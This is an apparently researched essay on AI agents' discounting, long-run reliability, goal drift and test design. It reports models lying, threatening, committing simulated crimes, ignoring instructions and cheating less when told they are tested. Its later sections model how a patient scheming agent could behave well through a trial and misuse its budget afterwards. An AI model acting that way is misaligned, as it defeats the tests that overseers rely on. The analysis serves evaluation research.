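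Falling rates could have a cause other than hyperbolic discounting. Fish and colleagues suggest that models may be allowing for the trouble of waiting for a payment. This explanation fits Gemini 3 Pro Preview fairly well. A constant rate of 9% plus a fixed charge of $1.34 for any delay would produce measured rates of 24.8%, 11.5%, 10.2% and 9.2% at the four delays. Repeating the test with $100,000 would help to separate the explanations, because a $1.34 charge would hardly affect the rates, while the hyperbolic formula predicts the same rates for any amount.

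### Answers that fit no discount rate

Smaller models often fail a more basic requirement. Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, offered several open-weight models from the Qwen3, Llama 3.1 and Olmo3 families a sum soon or a larger sum up to 180 days away. They modelled the probability that a model waits as

$$P_{\text{later}} = \sigma(b_0 + b_d\,d + b_p\,r),$$

where $d$ is the extra delay, $r$ is the percentage by which the later sum exceeds the sooner one (not an interest rate here), and $\sigma$ is a curve that rises from 0 to 1. A model that discounts should have a negative $b_d$ and a positive $b_p$, so that a longer delay requires a larger premium.

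Most of the models did not show this pattern. For Qwen3-4B, the fitted curve implied that the model required *less* compensation for longer delays, even when it reasoned before answering. Qwen3-8B was the clearest exception, but turning its reasoning on or off changed how much compensation it required. Yet reasoning made models more consistent on the study's general tests of rational choice.

This design can detect a model that gets the direction of discounting wrong, but it would miss the credit-holding agent's reversal. Some choices delayed both payments, for example to 14 and 28 days, but the fitted formula contains only the gap between the two dates, so it treats that choice the same as one between today and 14 days.

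Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026) found in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* that the result can also depend on the test used. They gave models a 27-item questionnaire that psychologists use to estimate $k$. Qwen3-4B scored 0.0025 a day, and a Claude model and a Gemini model each scored 0.0016, compared with 0.013 for a human control group. By this measure, the models were several times more patient than people.

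The researchers then raised or lowered the later reward in each item to find where the model would change its choice. For Qwen3-4B, the median $k$ rose to 0.018 and the highest was 0.657. The model changed its choice on 10 of the 27 items when it wrote out its reasoning first, compared with 26 when it answered directly. In one case it preferred $31 today to $620 in a week. While playing a heroin user, it preferred $47 today to $924 in 160 days but chose $925 after the same delay, and its written reasoning was almost the same for both answers.

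Even the patient questionnaire scores imply steeper discounting than *EconEvals* found. At $k = 0.0016$, $100 today is worth the same to a model as about $129 in six months. For the 16 models that Fish and colleagues tested, the equivalent amount was between $102 and $106. The two studies used different prompts and sums, and probably different versions of the models, so the gap has several possible causes. But an evaluator's forecast would be very different depending on which study's discount factor they used.

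Rios-Sialer and colleagues also tested whether 30 models could take a deadline into account. The models chose between $20,000 in six months and a much larger sum in ten years. The deadline was one, two or five years, so only the smaller sum could arrive in time. Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 chose it half the time, almost always because it was listed first. Several frontier models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, chose correctly in at least 95% of cases.

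Claude Sonnet 4.6 made no errors on the deadline questions, but when the researchers stated no deadline, its choice depended on the order of the options. It chose the ten-year option almost every time if the six-month option came first, but only about 20% of the time if the order was reversed. A discount factor fitted to these answers would mostly measure the effect of option order.

### A time preference located inside a small model

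Rios-Sialer and colleagues also looked for the parts of Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 that determine these choices. One method was *activation patching*, which copies internal activity from the model's run on one prompt into its run on another to see whether the answer changes. If copying one component's activity makes the model switch from the sooner reward to the later one, that component helps cause the choice. This method and three others pointed to layers 17 to 35, with a particularly strong effect at layer 24.

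Before the model begins its answer, its internal activity arranges time horizons in order, from seconds to centuries. Over the few tokens between the user's message and the reply, a division between short-term and long-term choices replaces this ordering. The researchers could shift the choice toward either the short or the long term by adding a fixed pattern of numbers to the activity in one layer, a technique called *steering*. At layer 22, steering multiplied the odds of a long-term completion over a short-term one by about 3.4, but stronger steering degraded the text.

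The study gives some evidence that the model's time preference is more than a matter of wording, since changing the model's internal activity changes its choice. It doesn't establish that the model applies the same discount factor across tasks. The same layers also contain information about whether a chain of reasoning is reliable, so they are not dedicated to patience. The steering experiments used short choices and open-ended text, and the researchers leave multi-turn tasks to future work.

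In the patching experiments, many components in these layers affected the choice when prompts stated a time horizon, but when prompts stated none, the choice depended mainly on attention components in layers 21 and 22. The result for prompts without a horizon comes from only ten pairs of prompts. If the difference holds more widely, telling an agent when a truncated test will end may engage parts of the model that play little role when it works without an end date.

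### Whose patience the answers measure

A model's answer about money may describe what people usually do, or what would be good for the user, without showing how the model weighs rewards in its own work. *EconEvals* tells the model that it is "making a choice for a user", which invites advice. Gemini 3 Pro Preview once chose $100 now over $105 in a month, explaining that the user might need cash for emergencies and that $5 was not worth the mental effort of tracking a future payment. These reasons concern a person's life and would not apply to an agent deciding whether to finish a software test today or tomorrow.

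Models can also adopt a discount rate set by someone else. Fish and colleagues told 15 of the models which annual interest rate the user wanted, from 1% to 20%, and asked them to choose between sums close to the point of indifference. The models chose correctly in 94% to 100% of cases. This suggests that a developer can specify an agent's discount rate rather than rely on its default, at least for a single calculation.

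Vaguer instructions work less well. In *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance*, Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues (2025) gave 12 models a list of eight choices between up to 20 cents soon and 20 cents in four weeks, and asked each model for the first row where it would choose to wait. They then told the models to be "future-oriented" or "present-oriented" and compared the discount factors implied by their answers. The largest possible difference was 0.33, between factors of 0.95 and 0.62. Only DeepSeek-reasoner and grok-3-mini came near it. GPT-4o became less patient when told to be future-oriented, and grok-3 gave the same answer whatever the instruction.

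The list is too coarse to measure the patience of most models in *EconEvals*. If the discount factor of 0.95 applies to a delay of three or four weeks, even the most patient answer available implies an annual interest rate above 65%. The experiment is better evidence about whether models follow an instruction than about how patient they are without one.

Other research also suggests that language models' stated preferences can be consistent without predicting what the models do. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026), rankings fitted to seven models' choices predicted 94.4% of further choices of the same kind, but the paper's subtitle reports a "utility-behavior gap". *Mind the Gap* (2026) likewise notes that language models' stated preferences often diverge from their behavior.

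The time scale is also a problem, because an agent that applied these annual rates to its work would barely discount during a week-long task. A rate of 4.9% a year reduces a reward's weight by only 0.09% over a week, and a rate of 24.8% reduces it by about 0.5%. The rates inferred from an agent's answers about money therefore cannot explain why it would abandon a profitable project to avoid a three-day wait. With one action a day and the same reward limit and action gap as before ($R = 1$, $\Delta = 0.1$), the lower rate would raise the general bound on a sufficient test length to more than 240 years.

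### Patience inferred from actions

A few studies let models act instead of asking them what they prefer. Manakina, Bogdanov and Lung (2026), in *Delay-of-Gratification as a Multi-Agent Survival Micro-benchmark for Long-Horizon LLMs*, adapted the marshmallow experiment for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. At each of about 20 simulated minutes, the agent could eat for a reward of 1 or wait. If it waited to the end, it received 2. Agents ate in 24.1% of the 19,200 runs, and in slightly more than half of those they ate at the first opportunity.

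An agent with a constant discount factor should wait if that factor is above about 0.965 per minute. Once this agent or a hyperbolic discounter has chosen to wait, it should keep waiting, because the larger reward only gets closer. But about 13% of the agents that waited at first ate later. A fixed degree of impatience alone could not explain this, but random variation in their choices could, and so could the influence of other agents, whose actions they could see in some runs.

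The agent's assigned role mattered much more. Playing a child instead of an adult multiplied the odds of eating in a given minute by 66. When the researchers removed both the age and the craving for sweets from the instructions, nearly every agent waited to the end. Requiring the agent to question itself before acting raised the odds of eating by 42%. Patience in this experiment depended heavily on the prompt, so evaluators could learn little from a test about how the same model would behave under different instructions.

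Even actions do not measure patience directly. In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) tried to separate patience from other influences on an agent's moves in three games about shared resources and collective risks. Their model of an agent includes what it values, a discount factor, the probability that it considers only the next step in a given decision, habit, and random errors. They estimated all of these together from the agent's moves.

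A simpler choice shows the difference between discounting and one-step planning. Suppose an agent can take 1 now or a larger reward two steps later. With a discount factor of 0.5 per step, it waits if the later reward exceeds 4. If it considers only the next step, it takes the 1 however large the later reward is. Evaluators can tell these agents apart by increasing the later reward, much as Rios-Sialer and colleagues did with their questionnaire. Qwen3-4B's refusal of $620 in a week looks more like a fixed habit of choosing money now than a high discount rate.

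Abels and colleagues found that preferences estimated from standard questionnaires did not consistently predict play in the games, which supports the objection to questions about money. But models fitted to play in one game did help predict play in the others, which suggests that some of what drives an agent's actions is stable enough to measure. Abels and colleagues also cite work by Cook and colleagues that estimates discounting from a simulated job search, where an agent must accept an offer or keep looking.

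When models have to do the work, their choices also reflect preferences about the tasks themselves. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) required 20 models to carry out the tasks they chose. The models chose the short version more often when the task was tedious than when it was creative. An evaluator who looked only at the tedious tasks might conclude that the models were impatient, even though their choice depended on the kind of task.

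An agent may also understand that waiting is better and still not wait. *STOCKTAKE* (2026) tests for such failures in a 26-week stock-ordering task much like the warehouse example. The agent must infer hidden changes, such as a shift in demand, from noisy weekly reports. The benchmark compares the agent's orders with those of a reference policy that receives the same reports, and checks whether the agent's written diagnosis was correct when its order was wrong. If an agent correctly predicts that demand will rise in three weeks and still orders too little, its forecast did not cause the error. Evaluators could test whether impatience did by making the later sales more profitable and seeing whether the agent orders more.

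## What happens when language-model agents run for longer

If an agent orders too little stock in week 20, it may have been impatient from the start, or something may have changed since week 1. Experiments with longer runs can show a loss of reliability, meaning that the agent gets more steps wrong, such as entering wrong order quantities. They can also show a change of conduct, meaning that the agent starts to pursue different goals or use different means, such as lying to suppliers.

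The turnpike theorems suggest three explanations for a change late in a run, and the agent's behavior differs under each. If the agent is carrying out the last steps of an optimal plan, the change comes a fixed number of steps before the end, so a longer run postpones it. If the agent plans badly, its moves serve its own objective poorly, and a longer run won't necessarily postpone them. If its objective has changed, its moves serve the old objective poorly but consistently serve a new one.

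### How small errors add up

METR, in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), suggested that agents have less trouble with single steps than with stringing many steps together. Simple arithmetic gives one reason. Suppose an agent gets each step right with probability $p$, independently of the others, and a single error ruins the task. It then completes $n$ steps with probability $p^n$:

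| Reliability per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 0.6% | practically 0 |
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |

In this calculation, the agent has the same chance of error at every step, so a short test that measured $p$ precisely would predict the long run.

Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, tested the formula on nine models from 2024 and 2025. They worked on four artificial tasks, such as keeping track of account balances or following a hidden chain of links with a search tool. Across 10,664 runs, the formula fitted better than a straight line or a sudden threshold in 28 of the 36 combinations of model and task. Success fell fastest on the hidden chain, as four of the models show:

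| Model | 2 steps | 4 steps | 8 steps | 16 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 100% | 47% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 100% | 100% | 20% | 7% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 100% | 100% | 67% | 27% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 100% | 100% | 87% | 13% |

Three of these models had perfect records at four steps and very different ones at eight. A perfect short record is weak evidence because it is based on few runs. The success rates are all multiples of one fifteenth, which suggests 15 runs for each figure. An agent with 95% reliability per step has about a 5% chance of completing 15 four-step runs without an error, which would give it the same record as an agent that never makes errors, yet it would complete a 100-step task less than 1% of the time.

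The formula can also be too optimistic. Given Qwen2.5-72B's result at eight steps, it predicts a success rate of 76% at 16 steps, but the actual rate was 13%. Mittal argues that agents become more error-prone as a run goes on, because average accuracy per step fell from 58% in the first third of long runs to 44% in the last third. But average accuracy would fall even if the risk of a first error stayed constant, because agents rarely recovered from an error and more of them had already made one by the last third.

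Mittal's projections for well-known benchmarks are less useful. The paper puts average reliability per step at 61% and projects a 42% success rate on eight-step tasks, but the formula gives 2%.

None of these failures looks like the end of an optimal plan. The agent succeeds only if it reaches the end of the chain, so it gains nothing from careless late steps.

### Sudden drops and errors that agents can repair

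In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark called HORIZON to find out where agents fail. They measure a task's length by the number of actions an optimal agent would need, so an eight-step purchase is still a short task even if an agent takes 50 actions to complete it. They lengthen tasks by adding steps that no agent can skip or by combining several tasks. They collected more than 3,100 runs by GPT-5 and Claude 4 models on websites, operating systems, databases and simulated robots.

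In all four domains, success held steady or fell slowly at first and then dropped sharply. The drop came after very few added subtasks on websites, and after more in operating systems and databases. A test that stops before the drop therefore reveals little about when it will come, and results from one domain poorly predict those in another.

A language model, whose labels had agreed well with a human reviewer's on a sample of 40, then sorted the failed runs by cause. It attributed 72.5% of failures to what happened during the run, such as poor plans and accumulated mistakes, which suggests that the agents failed mostly at planning. It attributed the other 27.5% to limited memory, forgotten constraints and false assumptions.

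More recent models do much better on long tasks when they can check their work. *Beyond Final Scores* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, on 36 research and engineering tasks with time limits of 2 to 12 hours. The models worked step by step to improve a program or another model, and an automatic checker scored the results. Depending on the model, 5% to 13% of the scored rounds made the result noticeably worse. Yet six of the seven finished with at least 93% of the best score they had reached during the run.

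The formula $p^n$ leaves out this kind of repair. Suppose an agent has a 1% chance of going off track at each step, and once off track has a 20% chance at each step of noticing and returning. The probability that it is on track levels off at

$$\frac{0.20}{0.20+0.01} \approx 95\%$$

within about ten steps and stays there however long the run lasts. If the agent can never return, the probability is 37% after 100 steps and keeps falling. A test that ends at the first error cannot distinguish these two agents, because they make first errors equally often. Evaluators have to watch what an agent does after an error, and they also need to know which errors it can undo. A purchasing agent can correct a wrong quantity before the supplier ships the goods, but it may never recover a payment to a fraudster.

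### What METR's time horizon measures

To calculate an agent's time horizon, METR estimates how long each of its tasks takes a human expert, fits a curve to the agent's success rate as tasks get longer, and finds where the curve crosses 50%. As the estimates for the best models have grown, they have become less certain. In March 2026 Cotra put Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that correcting one modelling mistake lowered the estimates for recent models by up to 20%. By May, METR was warning that its tasks could not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours. November's figure of about a work week relies on longer tasks that METR has since added.

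METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that these figures measure how difficult a task is, not how long an agent can work alone. They are not planning horizons either. Agents are typically several times faster than humans on the tasks they complete, so an agent may finish a week's human work in a day or two. METR also excludes work that people could easily divide. It would count 1,000 separate one-hour math problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times. A year of warehouse orders would probably not count as a long task either, since anyone who knows the current stock can place this week's order in a few minutes. An agent could therefore have a time horizon of a week and still be untested on a year of simple, repeated decisions.

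A 50% success rate is also far below what most firms would accept. If errors occurred at a constant rate, an agent that completes half of all 40-hour tasks would reach 99% success only on tasks of about 35 minutes, but METR's data do not fit a constant rate. METR runs each task six times. On tasks that take a human between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If every run had an even chance of success, it would pass all six on fewer than 2% of tasks. GPT-5's failures therefore depend heavily on the particular task, and repeated runs of one task reveal little about how it will do on another of the same length.

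Fithian found that tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI models, while beyond 30 minutes difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Extending a trend from short tasks to long ones can therefore be misleading even when the question is only about reliability.

A program can check the answers to most of METR's tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the November update also included tasks that require judgment, and models did worse on them. The models designed evaluations, none of which METR's staff found useful, and they were worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments. An agent that runs a business for months will face many decisions that require judgment, where nobody can quickly check the result.

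### Models that start well and then pursue one goal

*Goal drift* is an agent's gradual move away from the goal it was given. In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) looked for it in tasks simple enough to follow move by move. Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini each did ten 100-step runs of every task. The prompt contained the rules, the full history and a separate score for each goal.

At each step of one task, the model divides at most ten units between two stocks, A and B. Each extra unit is worth less as a stock grows, and a penalty applies if the stocks become unequal. In one run, Claude 3.5 Haiku divided its units fairly evenly at first, then put all ten into A at every step from step 11 to the end. It earned about 254 points from the two stocks over the whole run, by the task's formulas, while an even division would have earned about 337. The inequality penalty in the last step alone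 was 460.

A short planning horizon cannot explain this, because even an agent that considered only the next reward would have switched to B. On the last step, ten more units of A earned 0.9 points, while ten units of B would have earned 6.3 and reduced the penalty. The end of the run cannot explain it either, since the pattern began 90 steps earlier. The model may have come to value only A, or it may have been repeating its recent moves. These records alone are not enough to tell which.

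Another task gives better evidence on that question. The model has to keep two quantities near a target while random changes push them up and down. It earns one point for each unit it adds, but if a quantity exceeds the target by more than ten units, the model loses ten points for each unit of excess. In one run, GPT-4o mini did well enough for about 40 steps to pass a 40-step window test, but then pushed one quantity far above its target.

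In another run, the same model added 15 units, then 20, then 25, and so on, with a few interruptions, up to 325. The quantity ended almost 11,000 above the target. If the model had adopted the goal of adding as much as possible, it would have had no reason to start with 15, because the rules set no upper limit. The steady increase looks more like a continued number pattern than an optimal plan for a new goal. Pihlakas and Kuriakose list such self-imitation among their possible explanations but did not test the cause.

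Another test was a version of the fishery problem. The stock can grow to 20 units, and at that level an agent can harvest five units at every step without reducing it. Near the end of one run, GPT-4o mini had a full stock but harvested two, three and four units in turn, an average of three. At step 100 it took two units and left the rest. An optimal agent that knew the run was ending would have harvested everything, despite the penalty for a sudden change. GPT-4o mini had reached the best steady stock but did not follow the best policy there, and it showed no exit phase.

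Claude 3.5 Haiku tended to harvest too much, which could be optimal for a very impatient agent. When the stock is fairly large, a unit left in place becomes about 1.4 units by the next step, so harvesting early makes sense only if the agent's discount factor is below roughly 0.7 per step.

Both models largely succeeded when they had only one quantity to keep near its target, so the number of steps alone did not cause the failures. A hint about balance improved results on the two-stock task but did not eliminate the problem. Pihlakas and Kuriakose chose their examples to illustrate types of failure and give no overall rates. Some runs went well throughout. Both models are much weaker than current ones.

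Models of the same generation also behaved unexpectedly in business simulations. In Vending-Bench (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), a model runs a simulated vending-machine business. According to Pihlakas and Kuriakose's summary of the results, models lost coherence in long runs and could send increasingly threatening messages when things went badly. These threats do not establish that a model's objective changed, because an agent still pursuing profit may threaten a supplier after wrongly concluding that the supplier cheated it.

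### Five worlds with the same rules

Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026), in *Emergence World*, studied conduct over 15 days in simulated towns of ten agents. The agents could move around, trade, write, vote on new rules and attack each other. They died if they ran out of energy or if the others voted to remove them. Every agent received the same rules against theft, violence, arson, deception and hoarding. Four towns each used a single model, and the fifth used a mixture of all four:

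| Model | Survivors in its own town | Violations per 100 actions, own town | Violations per 100 actions, mixed town |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 0 | 0.04 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | 5.3 | 4.2 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 | 4.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | 0.4 | 0.5 |

The violations are assaults, thefts and acts of arson. Three agents survived in the mixed town. The Claude town had none of these crimes, but it had the most lies that the researchers could verify. In 18 cases, an agent asked others for credits and claimed to have none left when, according to the town's records, it still had some.

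Akkil and colleagues describe the differences in a model's behavior between its own town and the mixed town as *normative drift*, in which an agent's conduct moves toward the norms of those around it. The Grok agents, for example, broke rules about a tenth as often in the mixed town. But this compares behavior in different towns rather than early and late behavior in one town. An agent that always retaliates and never attacks first would also commit many violations among violent neighbors and few among peaceful ones, without any change in its policy or objective.

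The comparison also rests on small numbers. The mixed town had only three Grok agents, and one of them committed nine of their ten violations. Among the three Gemini agents there, the violation rate ranged from 0.6% to 7.8%. Something besides the model must therefore affect an agent's conduct, whether its assigned role, its experiences or chance.

Akkil and colleagues also suggest that early behavior could predict late outcomes. Crime totals in the towns diverged within the first week, and by then the kind of society each town would become was essentially settled. They present this as a promising research target but did not test a forecast. For the Grok town, a first-week forecast would have come too late, because all its agents were dead within four days. The researchers ran each setup several times with broadly similar results, so someone who knew which model was in a town could have predicted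 its general fate without watching it. To show that early observation improves predictions, they would need to predict differences between runs of the same setup.

Extending the early trend would have predicted later crime well in the Gemini town but not in the mixed town. Crime in the Gemini town rose almost steadily for 15 days, while in the mixed town it rose quickly and then levelled off. The researchers suggest that the agents in the mixed town had begun to restrain themselves or that the behavior had run its course, but the town had also lost seven of its ten agents, which left fewer to commit crimes.

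Deaths are also irreversible, like the purchasing agent's permanent contracts, so a small difference on the first day can permanently affect a town.

Emergence World placed real language models in a simulated town. *Agent Drift* (Rath, 2026) simulated the agents too. It projects that drift becomes detectable after a median of 73 interactions and that task success falls from 87.3% to 50.6% in systems that drift. These figures follow from the simulation's assumptions about how agents might behave and do not measure how often deployed agents drift.

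### Context and memory as part of the state

A language model's weights usually stay fixed while it works as an agent, so its next action depends on the text it receives, with some randomness. This text, called the *context*, includes its instructions, its recent actions and their results. If evaluators count the context as part of the state, the agent has a stationary policy even when its behavior changes during a run. The behavior changes because the long run reaches a state that the short test did not include.

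If they count only the warehouse as the state, the same agent appears to change its policy, because it places different orders when the stock is the same. Whether its objective has changed also depends on where the objective is stored. If part of it exists only as an instruction in the context, deleting that instruction changes what the agent is trying to do.

Many systems shorten a long context, often by replacing older text with a summary. Suppose a firm tells its purchasing agent never to sign a contract for more than a year. The system summarizes the context once a day, and each summary has a 99% chance of keeping this instruction. Once a summary drops it, later summaries cannot restore it. The instruction therefore has a 95% chance of surviving a five-day test but only a 30% chance of surviving four months.

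An agent can also ignore an instruction that is still in its context. Wang, Bai and colleagues call this catastrophic forgetting and distinguish it from the loss of text that no longer fits. In one of their examples of catastrophic forgetting, an agent is told early on not to modify sensitive system files but later deletes one. A longer context would help with lost text, but not with an instruction the agent has stopped attending to.

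Evidence is mixed on whether shorter contexts help. Mittal gave models the same operations with either the full history or a shortened one. Each doubling of the number of steps reduced the odds of success by about 36% with the full history and by half with the shortened one. Mittal concludes that the number of steps, not the length of the context, causes the decline. The experiment doesn't fully separate the two causes, because shortening the history can remove information the model needs as well as text that distracts it. In the tasks of Pihlakas and Kuriakose, the current state was enough to choose a good action and the history mainly gave the models a pattern to copy, so removing the history might have helped.

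Some agents also keep notes from one task to the next, so an early mistake can affect much later decisions. Li and colleagues compared agents with and without accumulated experience. Within a task, experience usually improved the next solution, but it could also preserve a false conclusion or keep the agent working on an inferior approach. Experience from other tasks raised DeepSeek-V4-Pro's average score by 0.093 on a scale from 0 to 1 and lowered Gemini 3.1 Pro's by 0.017, which changed the ranking of the models.

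A test that starts with empty notes therefore measures a different agent from the one a firm will have after several months, even if the underlying model is the same. The accumulated notes can make the agent's decisions better or worse. An agent that records which suppliers deliver late will choose better in its sixth month than in its first. An agent that wrongly records a reliable supplier as dishonest may never order from it again, and so never collect the evidence that would correct the note.

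## Agents whose goals extend beyond the test

The turnpike theorems compare plans that pursue one objective over different horizons. There, the length of a test changes how many rewards count, but the result of the test doesn't affect what the agent may do later. In real tests, it usually does. A firm that tries out a purchasing agent will give it a larger budget if the trial goes well and shut it down if it goes badly. An agent whose goal extends past the trial therefore has a reason to behave well during it. The agent gives up something in the entry phase to reach a state in which it can do more, much as the fishing fleet stayed in port until the stock had grown.

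### When waiting pays

Suppose the agent wants something that the firm does not, such as sending as much business as possible to one favored supplier. On the first day of the trial it could divert an order, which is worth $g$ by its own objective, but the firm would notice and shut it down. If it behaves well, it will control the whole budget $k$ days later and can then collect $G$. It forgoes the early gain if

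$$\gamma^k G > g.$$

For $g = 1$ and $G = 100$, the condition gives:

| Discount factor per day | Value today of 100 after a 300-day trial | Longest trial in which the agent waits |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.00002 | 89 days |
| 0.98 | 0.23 | 227 days |
| 0.99 | 4.9 | 458 days |
| 0.999 | 74 | 4,602 days |

In a 300-day trial, the agent with $\gamma = 0.95$ diverts the order at once and the firm finds out. The agent with $\gamma = 0.99$ waits, and its record looks the same as that of an agent that wants what the firm wants. A 50-day trial would expose only agents with a discount factor below about 0.912. If the first chance to divert an order comes on day 250 of the 300-day trial, even the agent with $\gamma = 0.95$ waits, because it has only 50 days left to wait.

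A short test therefore exposes impatient agents better than patient ones. Suppose one in ten candidate agents would misuse a large budget, and half of these have a discount factor of 0.95 and half 0.99. The 300-day trial removes the impatient half. Of the agents that pass, 5.3% would misuse the budget, and repeating the same trial will not lower that share.

This is consistent with the policy result. If the state includes whether the firm is still deciding, the patient agent follows one stationary policy of buying honestly during the trial and favoring the supplier afterwards. A window test shows this policy correctly, but only in the states that occur during a trial. In a truncated test, $G$ would drop out of the objective and every agent in the table would divert the order. But evaluators cannot create a truncated test just by ending the test, because the agent may still care about what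 happens afterwards.

The agent may also be unsure whether anyone is testing it. If it assigns probability $p$ to the possibility that diverting the order will make it lose $G$, it waits when $p\gamma^kG > g$. For a 300-day wait, $p$ must exceed 20% for the agent with $\gamma = 0.99$, but only 1.4% for the agent with $\gamma = 0.999$. A very patient agent can therefore pass a test without recognizing it, as long as it considers a test possible.

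A daily discount factor of 0.999 is not extreme compared with those found in the money experiments. An agent that discounted its own goals at GPT-5's rate of about 4.9% a year would wait 300 days for any gain more than about 4% larger than an immediate one. The experiments do not show that GPT-5 has such goals.

### Where a goal beyond the test could come from

Carlsmith's 2023 report *Scheming AIs* examines how training could produce an agent with a *beyond-episode goal*, which concerns consequences after the training episode ends. Carlsmith defines an episode as the period in which an action's consequences can affect the signal that adjusts the model. A schemer is a model that behaves well in training to gain power later in pursuit of such a goal, so it meets the waiting condition with training in place of the trial.

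Training does not directly reward beyond-episode goals. If a model openly gives up reward within the episode for something after it ends, training penalizes the model, whether the episode lasts five minutes or a month. Carlsmith still thinks that long episodes make such goals at least somewhat more likely. A model trained on month-long tasks gets used to reasoning about distant consequences and becomes better at predicting them, so it already has much of what a schemer needs. He also has what he calls a "very hazy" intuition that a model trained to care about a month or a year is more likely to end up caring about the indefinite future.

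However, a goal that extends one month already extends beyond a two-week test. An agent trained on month-long episodes may care about nothing beyond the month and still have a reason to behave well for two weeks if doing so lets it gain more in the third week.

Developers may try to instill long-run goals through short episodes because long ones take too much time to run. A company that wants an agent to maximize next year's profit cannot wait a year for each training result, but it can reward decisions that assessors think will raise that profit. This may give the agent a goal that extends beyond the episode, as intended, or it may teach the agent to impress its assessors instead. Carlsmith also warns that assessors may be able to judge that a decision will help the company over three years but not whether it will also harm others, so their rewards cannot separate the intended goal from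 a worse one.

Developers can also build an agent around a language model and give it a long-term goal in its instructions, without training the model on long-term results. Carlsmith would not call such an agent a schemer but expects it to pose some of the same risks. For example, a purchasing agent told to maximize this year's profit has a goal that extends past any two-week test.

Another argument is that training on short tasks holds back long-run planning. Skills that show their results only after a long run take many steps to train. A million steps covers 10,000 tasks of 100 steps each but only 100 tasks of 10,000 steps, so an agent trained on the long tasks gets far fewer final results to learn from. On this view, AI agents should remain relatively weak at long tasks. However, many long tasks also provide useful feedback along the way.

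The argument is stronger against long-run skills than against long-run goals. A model can learn from short texts how events unfold over years, and a little further training might direct that knowledge towards a distant goal. Meeting the waiting condition also takes little skill, because the agent does ordinary work during the trial and only needs to foresee that good conduct now will bring more freedom later.

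Carlsmith argues that people can pursue some long-run goals without giving an AI long-run goals of its own. Suppose someone wants to make a billion dollars within a year, legally and ethically, and can recognize good next steps but cannot devise a plan. An AI that cares only about immediate approval has a reason to suggest steps that work. It has nothing to gain by waiting, so a short test can cover its whole horizon. The method fails if people approve steps that only look good. Carlsmith also grants that developers may be unable to control how far a model's goals extend, and that training directly for long-term goals may be more competitive.

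### The case against relying on tests

In *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, published in *Science*, Cohen, Kolt and colleagues (2024) argue that long-term planning agents have an incentive to deceive people and escape their control. Because tests are unlikely to uncover this tendency in a sufficiently capable agent, they propose that governments ban developers from building such agents and strictly control the resources needed to build them.

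*Regulating Advanced Artificial Agents* (2024), from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, describes a dilemma for evaluators. To learn whether an agent would escape human control, they may have to give it an opportunity to do so. A real opportunity makes the test itself dangerous, but a capable agent may notice a fake one.

Because of the waiting condition, the argument applies to agents that can foresee a large later gain, are patient enough to wait for it, and believe that their present conduct affects their chances of getting it. A clean test record is weak evidence that such an agent has good intentions. But tests can be very informative about an agent that looks only a few steps ahead or takes whatever gain it can get now. Misconduct in a test is evidence against any agent, because neither a well-intentioned agent nor a patient schemer should misbehave there. The proposed ban would also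 cover agents with harmless goals, since the argument implies that regulators could not reliably distinguish them from agents with harmful ones.

*Position: AI agents should be regulated based on autonomous action sequences* (2025) also argues that testing advanced agents for existential risks can be dangerous. It proposes regulating agents based on the sequences of actions they take autonomously, which regulators could do without knowing the agents' goals. But an agent that needs approval after every ten actions may still plan a thousand actions ahead, so limiting how long it acts alone does not by itself remove the incentive to wait.

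Tests can also miss problems in agents that are not hiding anything. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports such a case, in which a model trained for long tasks failed in new ways during internal use.

### Noticing a test and planning for what follows

A model may detect a test without changing its behavior. It may also behave better during a test only because its training rewarded good behavior in situations that looked like tests. A model makes the investment that the waiting condition describes only if its behavior depends on what the test result will lead to.

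There is good evidence that recent models notice tests. Anthropic examines the internal activity of its Claude models during simulated audits and scores how closely awareness of a test is connected to a concrete choice. The blogger cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, reports that 43% of the transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2 reached the level that indicates such a connection, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. But as cheema points out, Anthropic says little about how much this awareness changes the model's behavior, or in which direction.

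In a small experiment reported in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the blogger peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 an obvious opportunity to cheat on one task. The model cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt stated that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behavior. The same statement lowered Fable 5.1's rate only from 57% to 53%. These results are tentative, because the work took a couple of days and used the change of wording that had seemed most telling in earlier tests. They show that the newer model responded to being told about a test, but not that it was protecting its chances of doing something later.

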